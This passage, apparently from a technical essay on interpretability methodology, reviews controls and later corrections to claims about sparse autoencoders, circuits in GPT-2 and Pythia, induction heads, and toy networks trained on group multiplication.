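Another control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores the direction each feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had a decoder frozen at random values, and the second had an encoder frozen at random values. In the third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If standard scores measure whether an SAE has learned the model's real features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than the restricted ones.

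On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, the ordinary SAEs scored close to the baselines on three measures. The headline scores for the SAEs and the baselines were 0.90 and 0.87 for interpretability, 0.72 and 0.69 for picking out a concept such as sentiment with a single feature, and 0.72 and 0.73 for causal editing. One example of causal editing is changing features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French. The SAEs had a larger lead on reconstruction, accounting for 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the baseline.

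The soft-frozen version came closest to ordinary SAEs on reconstruction and editing, but it is only partly random. At the limit of 0.8, a direction of length 1 still has a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 that training can set freely, and the encoder can adapt completely. The strictly frozen versions did much worse, accounting for only 58% and 60% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. The single-feature test was the only one where a frozen random decoder sometimes matched a trained one, with both scoring 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will line up with any concept by chance. The single-feature test therefore seems close to useless as evidence of learned features, while reconstruction and editing seem able to detect a fully random dictionary but not a partly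 random one.

The team's other experiment is harder to explain away, because they knew which features the SAEs should find. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others, as in real models. Four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and one of the other designs recovered three of the 3,200. So SAEs can find true features under some conditions, but designs with equal reconstruction scores can differ greatly in how many they find. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of one another.

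Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. Whether SAEs are useful in practice is a separate question that depends on how they compare with simpler tools.

### Problems that random networks do not reveal

*Dead Salmons*, in its revised version, distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researcher ran many comparisons without correcting for their number.
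- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** The researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by treating a probe's success as evidence that the network computes the concept.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and random networks expose many of the mismatches. But neither solves non-identifiability, because rival explanations may all fit the trained network far better than a random one. *Dead Salmons* calls this the deeper problem and illustrates it with a tiny network, much like the parallel circuits that Wang and colleagues described. The input X is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either part is enough on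 its own, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have perfect faithfulness. A preference for small circuits makes the problem worse, because it rules out {A, B}, the only complete account, and gives no reason to choose between {A} and {B}.

We can instead set X to 0 and force A to 1. The network then outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Similarly, forcing B to 1 while X is 0 refutes the theory that only A matters. We can design these tests because we know where the two pathways are. In a large model, researchers usually don't know which interventions would distinguish the rival theories.

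Méloux and colleagues showed how many rival explanations even a small network can have. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that did the task perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, which gives 85 × 535.8 ≈ 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might run. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

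As the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem, because they include every subnetwork that works, and many of those may differ by only a connection or two, which most people would consider the same explanation. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several tasks at once, at least up to four, so the problem may be smaller in language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But the finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly doesn't depend on how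 explanations are counted. The team argues that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show it.

Méloux and colleagues note that having several good explanations may not matter on a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different things and make identical predictions. The pragmatic view seems reasonable for a claim that a circuit is sufficient for a task, but it is less convincing for a claim that a circuit is *how the model does the task*, since an equally good rival counts directly against that claim.

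### How much depends on the analyst's choices

Searching for a circuit involves many choices with no single right answer, such as how to ablate the rest of the model and how small the circuit should be. A multiverse analysis repeats the search under every defensible combination of these choices and counts how often the conclusion changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applies this method to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the analysis and the pass marks in a dated public record before running it, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

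The grid combined seven search objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four ways of corrupting the prompts, four scores, three size thresholds, two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts. All the options came from published software. One search objective crashed every time, on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

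To compare the circuits, Mahale used a fixed program to turn each one into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. It gave the part of the model that matters most (early, middle or late layers) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1% of the combinations, followed by "late layers, sparse", with 28.5%. The chance that two combinations agree is roughly the sum of the squared shares:

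0.411² + 0.285² + seven much smaller terms ≈ 0.27

The other 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The choice of score mattered most, but even among pairs that used the same score, 59.4% disagreed.

Circuit size inflates the headline figure. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 connections or 10,000, the smallest and largest sizes available, so many of the disagreements are between circuits of very different sizes. Mahale therefore dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size. The disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, still above the pre-registered limit of 20%. This figure is more useful because it measures how often circuits of the same size locate the behaviour in different parts of the model.

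At a fixed size, however, the circuits were steadier than random sets of connections, which disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the searches do find something real. The advantage was clearest for circuits of up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random sets looked steadier, but only because sets that large touch almost every part of the model and nearly always produce the same statement. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a repeat on a Pythia model but had not run it when the paper appeared.

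### Different circuits, same computation

An obvious objection is that two circuits can look different and do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this in five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They split the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency, then searched for circuits three times per model in each band and in a mixture of all four, which produced 75 circuits.

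The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. But when the team tested the circuits on the other bands, connections found in only one band helped on all of them. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches in the same band also found different connections, but the circuits did the same thing. Without these tests, a researcher might have concluded that the model has separate machinery for rare words.

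A result of "no difference" is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a positive control. They trained small models on a task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the team's method detected the difference in all six. They also calculated that the main test could miss advantages of up to about 1 to 3 percentage points in accuracy.

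When scoring a circuit, most studies keep every connection that leaves its components, including ones that the search rejected. Keeping only the connections in the circuit lowered its accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable, because knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another got right (chance-corrected agreement was κ = 0.015). This reply is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, as expected from guessing between two names, so they had no shared ability to detect. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on about 92% of examples, so a low κ for them mostly means that their rare mistakes fell on different examples.

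The two studies are probably compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the search method fixed, and chose settings that gave working circuits. Mahale changed the method and settings as well. Within Mahale's grid, holding the sample of prompts fixed reduced disagreement by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the inputs hardly mattered there either. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from weak search methods, because a multiverse analysis treats every published option as defensible, even if some are worse. Bayat Makou and colleagues rejected a method from the family that Mahale used because, at the same circuit size, it recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of their larger models, against 79–99% for the method they chose.

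### Faithfulness scores that rank the worse circuit higher

Researchers could settle many of these disagreements if they could reliably tell which of two circuits is better. They normally compare faithfulness scores, which are based on how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better circuit gets the higher score. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on unseen prompts, or a correct answer in a task about comparing years. They called it misranking when the circuit that did worse on unseen prompts had the higher faithfulness score.

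Among circuits that four automatic search methods found for tasks in language models, misranking affected 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. It also occurred when the team swapped some components of known circuits for others instead of using a search method. In that experiment, the rate depended heavily on what they used to replace activity in the rest of the network. For the year-comparison task, it was 4.4% with activity from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros.

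Geng and colleagues think the cause is that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the replacement signals, even if it is a poor account of what happens in the intact model. To test this, they restored some of the model's normal signals in 100 persistent cases of misranking, and the ranking reversed in 96. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to misranking, but the team selected the cases, so the figure is weak evidence about misranking in general.

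The lower rates need some caution because some reversals may be noise. When the team used activity from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score typically did only one to four percentage points worse on the language-model tasks, and each task had just 100 test prompts. Still, 333 of the reversals on those tasks involved a loss of at least five points. The test on unseen prompts also replaces the rest of the network, so it doesn't directly measure the intact model either. But if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is often the wrong one of a pair, a better search for high-scoring circuits will not fix the problem.

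### Cost, delay and who ran the controls

The table compares the main controls with the methods or claims they tested. The delays run from the first prominent use of each method.

| Control | What it tested | Delay | Who ran it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Guided Backpropagation, 2014 | About 4 years | Google Brain and Berkeley | "Easy to implement" |
| Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | SAEs on language models, September 2023 | 16 months | University of Bristol | New SAEs for each random model |
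| Korznikov and colleagues, February 2026 | SAEs on language models, September 2023 | 29 months | HSE University and others | About 12 hours on one GPU per SAE |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, June 2026 | Automatic circuit discovery, April 2023 | 38 months | Technical University of Darmstadt | About 736 GPU-hours |
| Mahale, August 2026 | The IOI circuit, November 2022 | 45 months | One author | Six days from fixing the pass marks to the finished paper |
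| Geng and colleagues, October 2026 | Faithfulness scores for circuits, November 2022 | 47 months | Toronto and McGill | Not stated |

With SAEs, the delay was in repeating the random-weight control on larger language models, where the result was different. Cost is a poor explanation, since a university group could afford the experiments, and *Dead Salmons* points out that some null models need only a single pass through the network. Ignorance of the idea is also a poor explanation, since the test had been in print since 2018, and in 2023 both Bricken and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues included random-weight controls in the papers that introduced their methods.

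The delay with circuits is easier to understand. A total of 736 GPU-hours is about a month on one GPU, and some of the tools are recent. Mahale used a software library released with a 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues, and Geng and colleagues used a set of networks with known mechanisms from the same year. But Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that faithfulness scores shift with small changes in how researchers measure them, and for two years nobody varied that choice together with the others on this scale.

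Developers of a method do sometimes test its foundations. Three of the Bristol paper's four authors had already published an SAE design of their own, and all six members of Korznikov's team had introduced a different one five months before their critique. Neither team, however, had been the first to apply SAEs to language models.

*Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses, from its call for controls. The studies in this section can't show how often a control would overturn a result, because they are a lopsided sample. A method's failure on a control can be a paper of its own, while a pass tends to be reported in a few lines of the paper that introduces the method, as it was by Bricken and colleagues.

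## Circuit claims that later work narrowed or overturned

Five claims about circuits have histories clear enough to trace from publication to correction. Each history shows which test was missing, whether the researchers could have run it, and how long it took before somebody did. We can't use these cases to estimate how often such claims are wrong, because they are well known partly for having needed correction.

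### Where a model stores a fact

GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where the model stores such facts, and concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model store them. They then used their editing method, ROME, to change the weights of one of these layers so that the model named a different city. This success looked like good evidence that causal tracing had found the right location.

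The missing test was a negative control. If one layer stores the fact, the same edit should fail in a layer that doesn't. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that edits also worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact, and that a layer's tracing result did not predict how well an edit there would work.

Hase and colleagues cite 14 earlier studies that relied on the same reasoning, checking a location by editing the model there. They point out that a successful edit does not show that editing works better where the evidence for a location is stronger, that the edit has to be made at that location, or that no other location would work better. They knew of no earlier work that focused mainly on the link between location and editing.

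The control was feasible from the start because it only requires applying the same editing method to other layers. A separate team published it within about a year. One of its members, Been Kim, had also worked on the 2018 randomisation test for saliency maps.

ROME still works as a way to change a model's output. Tracing and editing may measure different things, so the control does not refute the tracing result. But if an edit works whether or not the edited layer stores the fact, a successful edit cannot confirm where the fact is stored.

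### Patches that create the signal they seem to find

Later in 2023, research on a finer kind of patching produced an explanation for this. Patching a whole component is a coarse test, because one component may carry many features. Some researchers had therefore begun to patch along a single direction in a component's activations, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues published in March 2023, finds the direction automatically by training it until the patch changes the model's answer in the intended way. The study of how Alpaca compares prices used this approach. But a successful patch does not prove that the model stores the variable along that direction.

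Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can succeed when the model makes no use of the direction at all. Two numbers are enough to see how. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, and later parts of the model read only the second. On prompts A and B the activations are

A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0).

The first coordinate differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but never varies, so they call it dormant. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. A lies at 1/√2 along the diagonal and B at −1/√2, so the patch moves B by √2 in the direction of v:

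(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the output changes. Patching along either coordinate alone would not have changed the output. Patching along the diagonal does because the disconnected coordinate differs between the prompts and the dormant one can affect the output.

Real MLP layers have plenty of room for this. A layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but their activations pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later in the model.

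Makelov and colleagues looked for real examples in the IOI task. The S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Mover Heads a signal about the position of the repeated name, and the team used DAS to find a direction for this signal in an MLP layer between the two sets of heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that layer. Patching along the new direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased the difference by 8%. When the team deleted the disconnected part of the direction, the effect of patching along it fell to 13.5%.

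They also tried a null model, replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

The same search gave a better result in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along a direction there removed 140.7% of the logit difference (above 100%, the average preference reverses), and the model chose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. Deleting the part of this direction that the Name Mover Heads cannot read reduced the effect only to 127.5%. The S-Inhibition Heads also write to this direction, as the original account of the circuit implies. This part of the IOI account therefore gained support, while the general claim about what a successful patch proves was weakened.

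The same geometry helps explain the fact edits. ROME adds a matrix abᵀ to a layer's output weights, so an activation x produces the extra output (b · x)a. The vector b picks out the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes the model towards a new, false answer. This can work even if the layer never stored the original answer. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits with a change along one direction. After they deleted the disconnected part of that direction, the change produced less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the false answer's probability.

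### The dispute over the word "illusion"

The developers of DAS replied within two months. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they reproduced the main IOI measurements but interpreted them differently. Patches along their own directions gave the intended answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP layer. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything, so they see no illusion to explain. They add that a logit difference can shrink a lot without any answer changing. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the same answer.

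Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with effects of this size would reliably change the answer. The reply makes a stronger case against the facts experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

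The reply's central argument uses a toy network from the original paper, with three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and an output of 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the real carrier of the signal and the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ as the illusion. Wu and colleagues apply the original paper's test to h₃ by splitting its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the correct output, 5. Patching along only the connected part gives 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so by that test h₃ is an illusion too.

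However, the answer of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and the connected part is shorter than that. At length 1 it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patched hidden values are

(1, 0, 1) + (4/√5) × (0, 2, 1)/√5 = (1, 1.6, 1.8).

The output is then 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the problem, although according to a footnote in the reply it would make the problem worse. This doesn't vindicate the original test, because the illusory diagonal has the same connected direction and also gets a perfect score. A network with only one output number is too small to show whether the test works.

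The two groups disagree more fundamentally about whether any direction should be called an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the geometry of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the real and illusory directions swap roles, and that the MLP layer could in principle contain two real signals that cancel out. They think this is unlikely, and the experiment with random weights supports them. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so finding a direction among them is little evidence of what training put there.

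The test came eight months after DAS and needed little more than splitting a direction into two parts. Atticus Geiger, first author on the DAS paper, gave the critics feedback and helped write parts of their paper before co-writing the reply.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

In October 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues published a broader test of the IOI circuit, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which covered six circuits. Two were positive controls from programs that researchers had compiled into a network, so the correct circuit was known. The other four were the IOI circuit, a circuit in GPT-2 small for choosing a later year, and two circuits from toy models, one that completes descriptions of Python functions (docstrings) and one that continues repeated sequences (induction).

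The team set three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed pieces of those.

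| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, because the paper's main text reports a pass while an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections met the standard.

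The failures on equivalence are the least surprising. The IOI circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits did so on 3% to 10%. Wang and colleagues had already reported that their circuit reached only 87% of the model's performance, so there was little reason to expect it to do as well as the full model. The minimality results were more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits also failed on independence, so they seem to contain unnecessary parts while leaving out some that matter.

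A circuit can fall short of these standards and still be a real discovery, so the team also compared the four circuits with random ones. The IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equal number of connections from the rest of the model. The team concluded that the circuits are "far from being random subnetworks".

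Passing the independence test means only that the test found no relationship, and the team did not measure how often it would miss one. The induction data consisted of just 40 sequences, so its pass may be weak evidence. In the IOI and later-year tasks, replacing activity throughout the model with activity from altered prompts did less damage than replacing it in the circuit alone. This did not happen when the activity was set to zero. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of its quality by itself.

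The tests came 23 months after the IOI circuit was published. Computing demands do not explain the delay, because the team's software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single GPU. The tests used experimental settings from the circuit-discovery paper by Conmy and colleagues, which one of the team, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had co-written.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

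The induction circuit did best of the four, but researchers had also made a much larger claim about its heads. An induction head attends to whatever followed the current token last time and predicts that it will come next again. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, it predicts "ley". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues set out to show in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that, in both small and large models, such heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt.

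"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. A model that uses context well should do better at the later token. In small models, this measure improved at the same stage of training as induction heads appeared, and removing the heads made it worse.

Most researchers, however, use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean a model's ability to get a new case right after seeing a few worked examples. Two teams working separately proposed another mechanism for this ability, function vectors, in 2023 and 2024. To find the heads involved, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then insert that average into prompts with shuffled example answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information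 about which task to do.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers removed 1% to 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring heads of each kind, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten worked examples per prompt. As in earlier studies, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did, which seemed to support the original claim.

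In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores, and in the others only 5–15% of the top induction heads did. But in most models, a typical function vector head still had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads. Removing a long list of induction heads is therefore likely to remove function vector heads as well.

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

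The ranking reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, though the gap shrank in larger models. The original claim still holds in part under its own definition, but it does not explain how large models learn from worked examples. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for learning from examples. Some function vector heads begin as induction heads early in training, but the researchers never saw a function vector head become an induction head. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more effective one.

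The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because researchers choose them by their effect on tasks like the ones in the test, while they choose induction heads by how they attend to repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt tested the heads on different tasks from those used to choose them, but this does not remove the advantage. The advantage is unlikely to account for the whole result, since it cannot explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

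The correction took 29 months. Researchers could already measure accuracy on worked examples in 2022, but a simple version of that test would have supported the claim, as it did for others. They could not design the control that changed the result until someone had described the rival mechanism.

### Two explanations of the same small network

Two teams came to different conclusions about the same kind of small network trained on a mathematical task, even though researchers can check every possible input, which should make it easier to settle on an explanation. The network is given two ways of shuffling five cards and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as the two combined. There are 5! = 120 shuffles, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions, and the trained networks answer almost all of them correctly.

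Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. It is possible to assign every shuffle a a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the shuffles. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two shuffles.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined shuffle.
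3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and use the sum of the diagonal entries as the score.

If c is the right answer, the two matrices in the last step cancel to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum.

Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with rotations as the matrices. To add 5 and 9, the algorithm gives each hour c the score 2 cos(30° × (14 − c)). The score is 2 at two o'clock, the right answer, and 1.73 at one and three o'clock.

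This claim had better evidence than most circuit claims. Two representations together explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the part of the neurons' activity that matched the more important representation of the combined shuffle, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. Deleting activity that the algorithm does not use did not hurt performance. The claim could have failed these tests, but none of them compared the algorithm with another that would also have passed.

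Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They noticed that most neurons received only a few distinct input values, each shared by a family of shuffles called a coset. One example is the set of all shuffles that move the card in slot 5 to slot 1.

On this account, different groups of neurons check different cards and slots. Consider the neurons that check whether the card in slot 5 ends up in slot 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some slot k, and the second shuffle moves the card in some slot m to slot 1. The card ends up in slot 1 only if k = m. In an example that Stander and colleagues work through, the first shuffle contributes 2k − 6 to the neuron and the second contributes 6 − 2m, so the total is

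(2k − 6) + (6 − 2m) = 2(k − m).

This is zero exactly when the slots match. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and finishing slots is enough to identify the combined shuffle.

The experiment that separated the two accounts changed the rule for each neuron's output. In these networks, a neuron outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. A match gives a total of zero, so it produces the same output as a negative mismatch, and the network needs extra neurons with the signs reversed to tell the two apart. If this explanation is right, replacing the rule with the absolute value, which is zero only for a match, should improve the network without retraining. The matrix account gives no reason to expect that improvement. Across 128 networks, Stander and colleagues report that the average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, with perfect accuracy.

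The coset account also passed tests in which it predicted failure. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution should stop matching slots from cancelling, and this reversal reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing both signs made no difference, as predicted.

Much of the earlier evidence fitted both explanations. Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives scores that correlate with the diagonal sums, so that correlation could not show which explanation was right. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

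Neither explanation was complete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. In the most important representation, the matrices rearrange a fixed set of five evenly spaced vectors. A shuffle's contribution to a neuron is the position of one of these vectors along a fixed line, so it has only five possible values, which produces the coset pattern. The matrices determine where each vector goes, which is why the first team found the representation in the network's weights.

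Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also tested the explanations in a way that relies less on judgment, by turning each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every question. An explanation that leaves out too much gives a low or useless guarantee, but never a false one. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five-card shuffles, and calculating the guarantee was three times as fast as checking every question. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave a useful guarantee.

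This is good evidence that the new account captures more of what the networks do. But more than half of the networks lack such a strong guarantee, and the same team also wrote the programs for the rival explanations. Defenders of those explanations might have written better programs.

The absolute-value experiment was feasible in February 2023, when the matrix explanation appeared. It needed a one-line change to a small network, but nobody yet had a theory that made the change worth trying. The guarantees relied on a technique from 2024, so neither of the earlier teams could probably have run that test.

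### How long the tests took and who ran them

Some critics were close to the people they criticized. Neel Nanda co-wrote the induction-heads paper, the matrix explanation and the critique of subspace patching. Stander and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them "not [to] hold back" for fear of offending him. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the original IOI paper and the study that narrowed the claim about induction heads. These cases don't suggest that researchers in the field routinely protect their claims from testing, though a critic without such contacts might have had a different experience.

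| Claim | Test that could have failed | Feasible when the claim appeared? | Who ran it, and the delay | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle MLP layers store facts, and successful edits confirm it (2022) | Make the same edit in other layers | Yes | Hase and colleagues, within about a year | Editing still changes outputs, but does not confirm a location |
| A successful patch along a direction locates a signal, as in IOI (March 2023) | Delete the disconnected part, patch the whole layer, randomise the weights | Yes | Makelov and colleagues, 8 months | The position signal in the residual stream |
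| 26 heads carry out the IOI task (November 2022) | Compare the circuit statistically with the full model and random circuits | Yes | Shi and colleagues, 23 months | A circuit much better than random ones, but neither complete nor minimal |
| Induction heads play a major role in in-context learning (September 2022) | Remove them while sparing function vector heads | Only the simpler version, which supports the claim | Yin and Steinhardt, 29 months | A role in predicting later tokens, and perhaps in training |
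| Small networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices (February 2023) | Replace each neuron's rule with the absolute value | Yes, but nobody had the rival theory | Stander and colleagues, 10 months; Wu, Jaburi and colleagues combined the accounts after 20 | The representations, as part of a fuller explanation |

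## Feature claims and the commitment to sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to decide what a circuit's parts are before they can trace it. They first used neurons, but since 2023 many have used the features of sparse autoencoders instead, because they believed that superposition makes neurons unreadable. The idea got its name from a single circuit in an image network, and one of the two researchers who found that circuit now thinks they misread it.

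### One circuit in an image network

In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata were studying how InceptionV1 recognises cars. A car neuron in one of its middle layers responds to windows above wheels. Instead of feeding another car neuron in the next layer, its signal goes to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues read this as superposition, and reasoned that a later layer could still tell cars from dogs as long as the two didn't appear together. They explained that such mixing would be a serious obstacle because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections to consider. They hoped that researchers could "unfold" such a network into features with one meaning each.

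Their interpretation implies that something in a later layer picks the car signal out of the dog neurons. They could have checked this by following the weights forward, as they had done to find that circle and spiral detectors use the curve detectors. The essay reports no such check for the car. More than six years later, in October 2026, Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing reads the combination. Cammarata called the circuit "the only one I ever saw" and knew of no second published circuit of the right shape.

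### What toy models established

Superposition could still be true despite its bad first example, and better support soon followed. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks that had to store more features than they had neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the work, describes one that had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored them in overlapping directions.

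The smallest interesting case has five features and two neurons. Draw the features as five arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. To read a feature, measure how far the activity points along its arrow. If only one feature is active, the readings are

- 1 for that feature
- cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for its two neighbours
- cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other two.

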